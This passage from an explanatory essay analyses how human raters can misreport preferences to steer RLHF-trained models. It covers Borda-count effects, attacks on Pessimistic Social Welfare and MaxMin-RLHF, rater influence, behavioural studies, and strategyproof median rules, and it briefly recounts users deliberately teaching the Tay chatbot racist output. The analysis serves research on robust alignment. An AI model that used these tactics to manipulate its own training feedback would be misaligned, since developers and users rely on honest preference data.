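An early version of the theorem went further and claimed that, when rewards sum to 1, honesty is strictly dominated for every group except those that value all their nonzero-reward answers equally. In the proof, the group moves a little reported reward from the worst answer it still values to its favourite. That misreport can backfire when the group also values some answers at zero. Suppose a group's rewards are (0.6, 0.4, 0), and honest reports would give a model that writes the three answers 10%, 60% and 30% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.300. At $\lambda = 0.2$, moving 0.1 of reported reward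 from the second answer to the first lowers the expected reward to 0.295. The favourite becomes more common, but so does the worthless third answer, which gains part of the probability the second one lost. When the lowest reward is above zero, the group can instead lower its report for its worst answer, so that no worse answer can gain probability.

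## How misreporting works when raters only compare pairs of answers

Most raters only choose between two answers, so they can't exaggerate by writing down a different number, as the groups in the RLHF Game can. Misreporting can still benefit them, because the reward model's score for each answer depends on how that answer did against all the others. A rater can therefore lower an answer's score by voting against it in a comparison that seems unimportant.

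### What a pooled reward model counts

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what a reward model learns when its input lacks information that affects the labels. The paper calls this information hidden context. If a developer pools everyone's labels, the rater's identity is hidden context, and the reward model has to give one score to an answer that some raters like and others don't.

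They prove that the scores rank the answers by Borda count. In the voting rule of that name, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate placed below it. For pooled labels, the Borda count of answer $a$ is the average probability that it wins a comparison,

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_b p(a,b),$$

where $m$ is the number of answers, $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$, and an answer compared with itself counts as one half. Theorem 3.1 says that $a$ gets a higher score than $b$ exactly when $BC(a) > BC(b)$.

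The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, since otherwise the score of an answer that always loses would fall forever. Under these assumptions the proof is short. At the best fit, every answer satisfies

$$\sum_{b\neq a} p(a,b) = \sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(\hat r_a-\hat r_b) + c\,\hat r_a,$$

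where $\hat r_a$ is the fitted score and $c$ is a small positive constant that comes from the penalty. The left side adds up how often $a$ actually won, and the right side adds up how often the fitted scores predict it will win, plus a small correction. If we add one half to both sides for the comparison of $a$ with itself, the right side becomes the same increasing function of the score for every answer. So an answer with more wins always gets a higher score.

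### Burying the rival

Suppose five raters compare three answers to a question. A is concise and correct, B is detailed and correct, and C contains an obvious mistake. Three raters rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none.

The two raters who prefer B can change this by labelling C as better than A. They still pick B over A and B over C, so each lies about only one of the three pairs.

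| Labels | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| One of the two puts C above A | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Both put C above A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B wins 7 to 6 even though it gained no points. A still beats B by three raters to two and beats C by the same margin, so A would win any election decided by majority vote on each pair.

The reward model now fits the labels badly. If the penalty on large scores is negligible, B's score is 0.31 above A's, so the reward model predicts that raters prefer B to A 58% of the time, although they chose A in 60% of those comparisons. With honest labels, A's score is 0.41 above B's. If the developer then trains a model that started with equal probabilities, using a KL penalty of strength $\lambda = 0.2$, the two raters' lie reduces the share of A from 88% to 18%.

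The lie works because the number of answers a rater places between two others is treated as the strength of the rater's preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is the average, across raters, of the share of all answers that each rater likes less than that one. An honest rater in the minority puts A one place below B. Moving C in between puts A two places below B, which has the same effect as reporting a larger gap in rewards. If the developer had collected only comparisons of A with B, the minority would have lost three to two and could not have changed the result by lying.

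This is consistent with the proof in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that RLHF is strategyproof when raters always pick the same side of a pair, because that paper measures a model's value by how it settles two-way choices when it picks each option as often as the fitted scores predict. In the example, such a model would pick B in 7 out of 15 choices whether or not the minority lied. The lie would only replace some of the A's with C's, which the minority likes least. Lying helps the minority when, after fitting the scores, the developer pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answer, as RLHF normally does.

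Burying a rival can also backfire. Suppose two of the other three raters rank the answers A, C, B and the third ranks them C, A, B. If the minority is honest, A wins with 7 points to 4 for each of the others. If the minority puts C above A, C wins with 6 points to 5 for A and 4 for B, and the minority gets its worst answer. So honesty isn't dominated here. It is also risky for both sides to bury their rival. With three raters on each side, honest labels give A and B 9 points each and C none, but if both sides bury, all three answers tie at 6.

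The harm from misreporting is harder to judge here than with numerical rewards, because honest numerical reports maximised regularised welfare but honest comparisons may not. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This helps the majority slightly but harms the minority a lot. Theorem 3.4 shows that no method using only anonymous comparisons can always avoid this problem, because even unlimited comparisons do not always reveal which answer has the higher average value.

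If the two raters in our example cared much more about getting B than the other three cared about getting A, their lie would raise the total value to all five. For instance, if each rater in the majority values the answers at (1, 0.9, 0) and each in the minority at (0.1, 1, 0), the total is 3.2 with A and 4.7 with B. But the lie works equally well when the minority barely prefers B, so a developer can't rely on it to correct the aggregation.

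### Seeing disagreement without removing the incentive

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning to help mitigate the problems of hidden context. The method gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. One version fits a mean and a variance for each answer, and the other fits probabilities for a fixed set of score levels. A wide distribution is a sign that raters disagree about the answer or judged it under conflicting instructions.

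They tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which instruction applied. With the mean-and-variance version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half, but only 53% on the two combined. The lower figure revealed that the combined data followed conflicting standards.

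The developer can also use the distributions cautiously, by scoring each answer at the bottom 1% of its distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 13.4% for the cautious version with fixed score levels. The cautious version was slightly less accurate on ordinary questions about helpfulness, at 66.2% instead of 68.2%. Cautious scoring was therefore useful when raters had conflicting instructions, but the raters in that dataset were not trying to steer the model.

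The cautious rule can make things worse when raters are strategic. After the two raters in our example have lied, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. The only distributions that exactly fit these figures put A above both other answers 60% of the time and below both 40% of the time. A therefore ranks last at the bottom 1% of its distribution, and B wins. With honest labels, either A or B could have the wider distribution, so the data would not determine which of them wins. A rater can therefore make an answer lose under the cautious rule by making it look controversial. The method can reveal that raters disagree about A, but the developer can't tell from it whether the disagreement is sincere, and raters still have an incentive to misreport.

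### Labelling as if with other preferences

Pooling raters' labels partly causes the Borda problem, so a developer might keep each rater's labels separate and fit a reward model to each set. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can manipulate this arrangement too. In their model, each answer has a list of known features, and each rater has a list of weights, called the reward parameter. A rater's reward for an answer is the sum of the answer's features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that feature. A strategic rater labels pairs of answers according to a false set of weights.

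Their first example has two raters and two answers. In hospital terms, the first feature measures how clearly an answer says what to do, and the second measures how fully it sets out the uncertainty. The emergency physician cares only about the first, with weights (1, 0), and the oncologist cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). One answer is mixed, with features (1/2, 1/2), and the other is blunt, with features (3/4, 0).

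| | Mixed answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency physician, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Oncologist, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Emergency physician, reported weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total if the emergency physician misreports | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The rule in this example is Pessimistic Social Welfare, which Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024. It estimates each rater's weights, allows for estimation error by assuming low values, and chooses the model with the highest total. With enough labels, the error disappears and the rule picks the answer with the larger total. That is the mixed answer if both raters are honest, but the blunt one if the emergency physician pretends to dislike discussion of uncertainty as much as she likes clear instructions. Her misreport raises her own value from 1/2 to 3/4, but lowers the oncologist's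 from 1/2 to 0 and the true total from 1 to 3/4.

By the Bradley-Terry formula, her honest labels would favour the blunt answer over the mixed one 56% of the time, and her false labels do so 68% of the time. She has to vote against discussion of uncertainty consistently across all the pairs for the fitted weights to be (1, −1).

Limiting the length of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) would not stop her. Her true weights have a length of 1 and her false weights about 1.41, but under a limit of 1 she could still report (0.45, −0.89). That would widen her reported gap between the answers to 0.56, enough to outweigh the oncologist's 0.5. So she can misreport which features she cares about as well as how much she cares.

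Kleine Buening and colleagues give a similar example for MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024 to protect minorities. The method chooses the model that gives the worst-off rater the highest value. The emergency physician again has weights (1, 0), but her colleague now has (1/2, 1/2), so the mixed answer is worth 1/2 to him and the blunt one 3/8. With honest reports, the lowest value is 1/2 for the mixed answer and 3/8 for the blunt one, so the method picks the mixed answer. If she reports (1, −1), the mixed answer's lowest value appears to be 0, and the method picks the blunt one.

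A rule that protects the worst-off rater thus rewards a rater for appearing worse off than she is. The example assumes that the model must always give the same answer, but language models can vary their answers. If the rule could mix the two answers, her false report would lead the model to give the blunt answer in four cases out of seven. Her value would then rise from 1/2 to 9/14, or about 0.64, rather than to 3/4.

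### How one rater can ruin the outcome

The damage in these examples is moderate, but Proposition 3.4 in the paper shows that under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic rater can destroy almost all of the value the other raters would have received.

The construction needs two answers, three features and a limit on the length of each rater's weight vector. In this example, there are eleven raters and the limit is 1. Ten raters care mildly about clear wording and nothing else, so each has weights (0.1, 0, 0). The eleventh cares only about whether the answer cites a particular journal and has weights (0, 1, 0). Nobody cares about the third feature, decorative headings. Answer P is clearly worded, with features (0.990, 0, 0). Answer Q is full of decorative headings and cites the journal once in passing, with features (0, 0.1, 0.995).

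If everyone is honest, P has a total of 0.990 and Q has 0.1, so the rule picks P and the eleventh rater gets nothing. Suppose the eleventh rater instead labels as if his weights were (0, 0, 1), the most he is allowed to care about decorative headings. Q's reported total becomes 0.995, just above P's, and the rule picks Q. The true total then drops from 0.990 to 0.1, with the eleventh rater getting all of the 0.1 and the ten others getting nothing.

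In the general version, a small number $\varepsilon$ takes the place of 0.1. The true total after the misreport is $\varepsilon$, and so is the strategic rater's gain. The closer the ruin comes to being complete, the less the person who causes it gets out of it. (The proof adds up the raters' values although the paper defines welfare as their average, but this doesn't affect the proportion lost.)

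The decorative headings make the misreporting easy to see, but the eleventh rater doesn't need them. He can't win by exaggerating what he really wants, because his weight on the journal is already at the limit and Q hardly mentions it. He can instead claim to value the headings, which nobody really values, or pretend to dislike the clear wording that the others like. If he reports (−0.995, 0.0995, 0), he cancels nearly all of their support for clear wording. P's total falls to 0.005, Q's is 0.010, and the rule picks Q.

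The limit on the weights matters more. The ten raters have true weights of 0.1 each, which add up to the most that one rater is allowed to report, so his report can count as much as all of theirs together. If each of the ten put the maximum weight on clear wording, P would start with a total of 9.9. The eleventh rater could then change the gap between the answers by at most about 1.41, and P would win easily. The proposition therefore describes a majority with weak preferences and one rater who fakes a strong preference.

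It also relies on the other ten reporting honestly. If just one of them responded to the report about headings by reporting (1, 0, 0), P's total would rise to about 1.88. The rule would again pick P, the better answer, but only because two raters had misreported.

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty makes the worst case milder, because the model doesn't switch entirely to whichever answer is slightly ahead, but a rater can still lower the true total by misreporting. Suppose the initial model writes P and Q equally often and $\lambda = 0.2$. With honest reports, the true total is 0.98. The report about headings makes the two totals almost equal, so the model writes each answer about half the time, and the true total is 0.54. But the eleventh rater can do better by combining both tactics in the report (−0.70, 0.07, 0.71). The model then writes Q 89% of the time, and the true total falls to 0.20.

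Kleine Buening and colleagues strengthened their summary of this result for publication. In the preprint's abstract, they warned of "a substantially misaligned policy" when one rater is strategic. In the abstract published at NeurIPS 2025, they write that one strategic rater can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare". In the preprint's construction, the loss can come arbitrarily close to all of the achievable welfare. The limits on weights and features still cap the absolute loss, so it can grow without bound only if those limits do too.

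## Whether real raters have the motive and the influence to misreport

The strategic raters in these examples care how the model answers, know roughly what the others will report, and supply a large part of the data. Someone who compares answers for a living may meet few or none of these conditions.

### Why a paid rater might as well be honest

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a proposal for auditing the conditions in which people label, describes the usual workforce as paid annotators in managed operations, often crowdworkers or contractors. A contractor paid a fixed amount per comparison earns the same whichever answer she picks. Her written guidelines tell her what to reward, so she has little reason to consult her own taste, and she may never use the finished model. Working out how to misreport to her advantage would take time that she could spend on the next comparison.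 If she does misreport, it is more likely to be to please whoever checks her work than to change how a chatbot writes. A sceptic can add that she is one of hundreds or thousands of raters, so even a determined effort would make no visible difference.

This is a good argument about the workers it describes, although it assumes that pay is all they care about in the job. The claim about numbers is easier to check because it is mostly arithmetic.

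### How influence shrinks with the number of raters

Suppose the initial model writes two answers, one short and one long, equally often. Each of $n$ raters labels this pair the same number of times, and the developer pools the labels. If everyone is honest, half the labels favour the short answer. One rater has a true reward gap of 1 in favour of short answers, so when she is honest she picks the short one 73% of the time. If she instead picks it every time, its share of the pooled labels rises by $0.27/n$.

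| Raters on this pair | Short answers from the trained model, $\lambda = 1$ | Short answers from the trained model, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.4% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| 100 | 50.3% | 51.3% |
| 1,000 | 50.03% | 50.13% |

A weak penalty magnifies her influence by up to five times here, but a hundred raters are enough to make it small.

Kleine Buening and colleagues have a term for a rule that leaves only a limited incentive to lie. They call it $\varepsilon$-strategyproof if no rater can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by misreporting. For two answers, an even initial model, plenty of labels and $\lambda$ no higher than 1, a short calculation gives a value for $\varepsilon$. A rater with a reward gap of $d$ can raise the probability of her favourite by at most $(1-\sigma(d))/(n\lambda)$, and each unit of probability is worth $d$ to her. The product $d\,(1-\sigma(d))$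 never exceeds 0.28, because a rater with a strong preference already picks her favourite almost every time, while one with a weak preference has room to exaggerate but little to gain. So

$$\varepsilon = \frac{0.28}{n\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.2$, this is 0.7 for two raters and 0.0014 for a thousand. A contractor would be unlikely to give up even a minute's pay for the smaller amount.

A rater's influence, though, depends on how many people judge a given kind of answer, which can be far fewer than the total number hired. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment that imitated RLHF labelling, each pair of items received about 135 ratings, so one participant supplied less than 1% of them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a study of which model responses people in Malaysia find acceptable, assigned each prompt to three participants, so that two could form a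 majority. With three raters, any one of them decides the label whenever the other two disagree, which happens half the time if those two are equally likely to pick either answer. With 135 raters under majority rule, one rater would decide the label about 7% of the time, and less than 0.5% of the time if 60% of raters favoured one answer.

Both are research designs, and laboratories may do things differently. A reward model also learns from many prompts together, so deciding one label doesn't necessarily let a rater steer the model. But a company with a thousand raters could have only three qualified to judge answers about chemotherapy, and each of them would supply a third of the labels on that subject.

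Raters can also keep their influence in a large workforce by coordinating. If 100 raters out of 1,000 exaggerate in the same direction, they have the same effect as one rater in ten, and at $\lambda = 0.2$ the model writes 63% short answers. Hiring more people doesn't help if the coordinated group grows in proportion. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that shared working conditions may correlate raters' labels even without an agreement, so that a large workforce provides fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

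Organisations that act as raters, such as the hospital departments, each have a large share of the influence from the start. The provider in the RLHF Game adds reported rewards instead of averaging them, so a group's exaggeration shifts the odds between two answers by the same factor whether there are two groups or two hundred. Adding groups protects the outcome only if the other groups favour one answer so strongly that this shift no longer matters.

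Even the small influence in the bottom row of the table may tempt a rater who cares about how the model treats other people. An increase of 0.13 percentage points hardly matters to someone who asks the model ten questions a year, but over a million answers to the public it adds about 1,300 of the kind she favours. Somebody with a political cause might think that worth a few dishonest ratings, for the same reason that people vote in large elections.

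### Who supplies the labels now

Ordinary users have a better reason than contractors to care about the model, and developers collect their preferences too. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) notes that major companies employ teams of full-time annotators, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT also occasionally shows a user two responses to the same query and asks which is better. The user knows what the query was for and will probably ask others like it. Nobody pays the user to label carefully, and the company can't easily plant questions with known answers, because users write their own prompts.

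A user who always clicked on the shorter response, to teach ChatGPT brevity, would therefore have a motive to misreport and face few checks. But this user is one of a very large number, and cannot know how much weight the click carries or whether it is used in training at all. Contractors can supply a noticeable share of the labels in a specialised field, but they have little reason to care how the model turns out. So in ordinary RLHF, motive and influence tend to belong to different people, unlike when departments commission a model together.

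The more developers train on checkable answers and AI preference labels, the less a strategic rater can influence the model. Ghafouri and colleagues take seriously the view that these methods will make preference data less important, but argue that human preferences are still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, and that human judgments still shape what counts as acceptable even in systems built for reasoning. Using AI judges doesn't settle conflicts between groups, because somebody has to decide what the judge should reward, and interested groups can try to influence that decision instead. Outsiders can't tell how much influence raters still have, because there are no public figures on the mix of training signals.

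### What people do when they know an AI is learning from them

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people choose differently when their choices will train an AI. Participants were responders in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Each participant responded to 24 proposed splits of $10, half from an AI and half from other people, that offered the participant between $1 and $6.

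The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. They told a control group of 103 nothing about training. People who thought they were training the AI rejected more offers of $3 or less (p = 0.01), but the two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 or more. Participants responded to the AI's offers much as they did to other people's.

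Participants might have rejected unfair offers for their own later gain, because a fairer AI would make them better offers later, when the bonus rate was due to triple. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 339 recruits and told one group that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group training the AI for themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group.

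Participants gave up very little money. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and well under a cent on average. Still, the result weakens the sceptic's claim about motive. A rater who will never use a model may care how it treats others and change her choices accordingly.

The experiments are weaker evidence of tactical misreporting. No participant knew of a rival who was trying to train the AI in another direction, and the researchers didn't say how the AI would learn. A rejection misstates which offers the person would accept if the choice weren't used for training, but it may be a sincere instruction about how an AI should divide money, so whether it is false depends on how the developer interprets it.

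Later work by the same researchers makes it look less likely that people change their behaviour as a deliberate tactic. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported the change across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained an AI before went on behaving as if they still were. People using a tactic should stop when it can no longer achieve anything, so the researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

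*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) went on to separate fairness from profit. Participants trained an AI that would respond to their own proposals in a later session. Accepting low offers would earn them money immediately and teach the AI to accept the low offers they could make later. Across three experiments, participants still rejected the unfair offers. The researchers infer that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI.

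So these participants pushed the AI towards a norm and passed up a profitable lie. This is some reassurance that raters won't attempt elaborate misreports, such as overrating a middling answer depending on what they expect other raters to report. It is less reassuring about simple misreports, because a rater who strongly dislikes a style might rate it as worthless by instinct, without any calculation.

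### People who train their own recommendations

A study of recommendation algorithms provides evidence of more deliberate behaviour. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They kept 657 after excluding people for technical faults, failed attention checks and extreme values. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the researchers wanted to learn what the general population likes.

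Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the rest neither. The player in fact chose songs at random for everyone, so differences in the music could not explain differences in behaviour.

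Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. The prospect of personal recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes and made people skip faster. It added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who used music services more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among the others (p = 0.03 for the difference). This difference is consistent with people trying harder to influence a system when they have more to gain from it.

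Cen and colleagues doubt that participants were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted, partly because the group that was told about listening time used fewer likes and dislikes than the group that was told nothing, although its instructions didn't mention those buttons. People seem to have already believed that likes matter, and to have pressed the buttons less when they learned that listening time counted.

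But a person who presses "like" more often may not be lying. She may just be pressing it for more of the songs she likes, and the counts would look the same either way. The survey at the end provides clearer cases. One participant hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up in the hope of hearing similar bands. Another sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. About 47% of participants described doing something like this on the platforms they use, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. The 47% is a rough figure, because ChatGPT sorted the answers and Cen and colleagues report a standard deviation of 19 points around it.

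The Blink-182 fan gave a false label on purpose to change what a system would do, which is the behaviour that RLHF theorists worry about. But the fan's situation was much more favourable to misreporting than an RLHF rater's. The recommendations were personal, so the fan's clicks had full influence and no other listener's clicks counteracted them. The fan was also trying to get a crude algorithm to reflect a real taste, whereas the emergency physicians exaggerate to outweigh the oncologists. People who would misreport to convey their own tastes may not do so to outweigh other people.

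Nobody seems to have tested directly whether RLHF raters label strategically, at least in recent preprints, so the evidence remains indirect. Labels alone can't show whether they do, because a misreport looks like an honest report from someone with different preferences. An experimenter could give raters known and conflicting stakes in a shared model, then tell only some of them that their labels will train it. Varying the number of raters would show whether people stop exaggerating when their influence becomes small, or continue like the participants in the ultimatum game.

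### False labels that are not tactics

The experiments by Cen and colleagues and by Treiman and colleagues both test whether people behave differently when their choices affect a system. This test is useful for detecting tactical misreporting because a tactical rater would label honestly if the labels could not change the model, while most other sources of bad labels would remain.

| Cause | Would the labels change if they could not move the model? | What they tend to look like |
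|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Yes, the rater would report real preferences | Honest labels from someone with other preferences |
| Sabotage | Yes, the rater would have nothing to spoil | Support for answers that almost everyone dislikes |
| Low effort | No | Hasty or random choices |
| Misunderstanding | No | Consistent answers to a different question |
| No settled preference | No | Different ratings of the same content |

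Saboteurs, like tactical raters, want to influence the model, but their aim is to make it fail. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

Low effort is probably far more common. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, the researchers excluded 158 participants for wrong answers to check questions and another 18 for working too fast. They kept 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. Cai and Li represent careless users with a number from 0 (tossing a coin) to 1 (choosing as the population at large would). This is a sensible model of inattention, but it can't represent a user who pays close attention and exaggerates.

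Misunderstanding is harder to spot. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who interpret "helpful" differently, with some taking it to mean informative, others emotionally supportive, and others easy to act on. Each rater can apply one meaning consistently and pass every consistency test, so the developer may wrongly conclude that the raters have different values when they only disagree about what the word means.

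Ghafouri and colleagues are mainly concerned with raters who have no settled preference to report. They searched two datasets for people who had judged the same or very similar content more than once, using a computer measure of similarity in meaning to find the matching pairs. PRISM contains scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, both on scales up to 100. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if one rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more. This applied to 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

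One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings, "Hello" and a routine offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. No obvious tactic would require this. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the next. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which raters scored identical content inconsistently. They classified 57% as having no real preference behind them and 32% as preferences that the rater made up on the spot. The sample is small, and the labels depend on the researchers' interpretation of the content.

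The PluriHarms pairs need more caution, because some prompts differed in ways that should change the rating. For prompts the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings still differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave harm ratings 13.19 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. This helps explain why the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters.

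Their abstract also attributes a shift of over 13 points in mean ratings to the filtering, but in the body of the paper that figure is the gap between the two halves. If the halves were equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points. The flipped verdicts are therefore more telling. They show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

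Filtering out inconsistent raters would not stop strategic misreporting. A rater who always labels according to the same false preferences is perfectly consistent, so the filter would keep her. If a developer starts with 100 raters and drops the less consistent half, her share of the labels doubles from 1% to 2%.

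## How far truthful reporting can be secured without payments

Developers would rather not exchange payments with their raters, and Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical" in real applications. Without payments, the training rule itself has to make honesty the best choice for raters. If their preferences can take any form, voting theory shows that such a rule must ignore most of what they report.

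### A limit from voting theory

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to voting rules that always name a single winner. If voters may rank the alternatives in any order and at least three alternatives can win, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the winner is always the same voter's favourite among the alternatives that can win. But with only two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the alternative that the voter likes less.

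Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. Any such rule that is strategyproof must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ballot or always chooses between the same two alternatives. The best-known example is random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random and picks that voter's favourite.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to RLHF by turning an election into a training problem with one prompt, where the alternatives become answers and the voters become raters. A rater's reward is 1 for the answer ranked first, slightly less than 1 for the second, and close to 0 for the rest, decreasing with rank. These rewards preserve each voter's ranking, so any training method that picks an answer from the raters' reports is also a voting rule. If no rater can gain by misreporting, no voter can either. By the theorem, a strategyproof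 method must therefore either always follow the same rater or choose from at most two answers, whatever the raters report.

A method that always follows one rater, or that only picks between two fixed answers, can choose an answer far worse for the raters than the best one. Suppose there are five raters and the method always follows the first, who ranks A first and B second. The other four rank B first and A last. The method picks A even if A's total reward is 1 and B's is almost 5. If the method instead picks between two fixed answers, all five raters may put both near the bottom, and the total is then close to zero. With $k$ raters, a strategyproof method can therefore guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare, which here means the sum of the raters' true rewards with no regularisation penalty.

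The proof has a gap in how it handles methods that use chance. Gibbard's lottery theorem requires honesty to be best for every set of rewards that fits a ranking, but the construction guarantees this only for the rewards it assigns. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* notes that nobody has an explicit description of all strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected value.

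The bound itself still holds, and a short argument proves it. Suppose each of $k$ raters values only one answer, her favourite, and no two raters share a favourite. If a rater multiplied her rewards by 1,000, she would still prefer the same models. A strategyproof method must therefore give her favourite the same probability at either scale, or she would report whichever scale served her better. Now suppose every favourite is worth 0.001 to its supporter. At least one favourite then has a probability of $1/k$ or less. If its value to its supporter rises to 1, its probability stays the same. The best model would always write that answer, for a total reward of 1, but the method's total is at most slightly above $1/k$.

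No method can improve on this guarantee, but random dictatorship matches it when no reward is negative. It gives each rater's favourite model a $1/k$ chance of being chosen, so the expected total reward is at least $1/k$ of the sum of each rater's reward for their own favourite. No model's total reward can exceed that sum.

### What the worst case covers

The bound holds even with unlimited labels, so it isn't a result of estimation error. For every strategyproof method, some set of preferences brings welfare down to about $1/k$ of the optimum, though real raters may not have those preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote in their preprint's abstract that any strategyproof algorithm "must perform k-times worse" than the best one, and they added "in the worst case" in the abstract published at NeurIPS.

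In the earlier hospital example, the emergency department's rewards for answers A, B and C were (1, 0.7, 0.2) and the oncology department's were (0.2, 0.7, 1). If the hospital tosses a coin to decide which department to follow, the model writes A or C, each worth 1.2 in total. B is worth 1.4, so the coin toss achieves 86% of the best total, well above the 50% guaranteed for two raters. However, the model never writes B, the answer that both departments find acceptable.

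A developer with a thousand raters has little need for exact strategyproofness, because none of them can gain much by misreporting. The bound is therefore less worrying for large workforces than it looks, even though $1/k$ is tiny. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports a warning against applying voting theorems to RLHF uncritically, because the model and the prompts it receives keep changing, unlike the candidates in an election.

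### Why a median resists exaggeration

The theorem assumes that voters may rank the alternatives in any order. Better rules are possible if the developer knows more about the structure of the choice.

Suppose a model has one feature to set, the amount of detail in its answers. Three raters report weights of −1, −0.2 and 0.6, where a negative weight means that the rater wants less detail. The developer combines the weights into one number and makes the model as concise as possible if the number is negative, or as detailed as possible if it is positive. The mean and the median are both −0.2, so either would make the model concise. If the third rater reports 5 instead of 0.6, the mean rises to 1.27 and would make the model detailed, but the median stays at −0.2.

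Neither of the other raters has a reason to misreport under the median rule, because both already get the concise model they want. More generally, *Algorithmic Impact* proves that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it works like a menu. The other raters' reports determine which models are on a rater's menu, and the rule gives her the one she likes best. The others reported −1 and −0.2, so the third rater's menu contains only the concise model. If they had reported −1 and 0.6, her menu would contain both models, and an honest report would get her the one she wanted.

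Medians also work for choices of degree. The median is strategyproof when each person has an ideal point on a line and likes an outcome less the further it is from that point, a case the economist Hervé Moulin studied in 1980. When the hospital averaged the two departments' preferred percentages of long answers, 30 and 70, each department gained by exaggerating. If a third department wanted 50 and the hospital took the median, the result would stay at 50 even if the first two reported 0 and 100.

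The median has this protection because it ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose three raters' true weights are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.6. The median makes the model concise, although a detailed model would be much better for the third rater and only slightly worse for the other two.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Raters in RLHF label pairs and don't report weights, so a developer who wants to take a median must first estimate the weights from the labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). As in their earlier examples, a rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's $d$ known features. Each of the $k$ raters labels $n$ pairs.

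1. For each rater, the method finds the weights that make that rater's labels most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. Around each estimate it draws a confidence set, which contains all the weights that remain plausible given the labels. The set shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, and it is widest in directions that the rater's pairs hardly tested.
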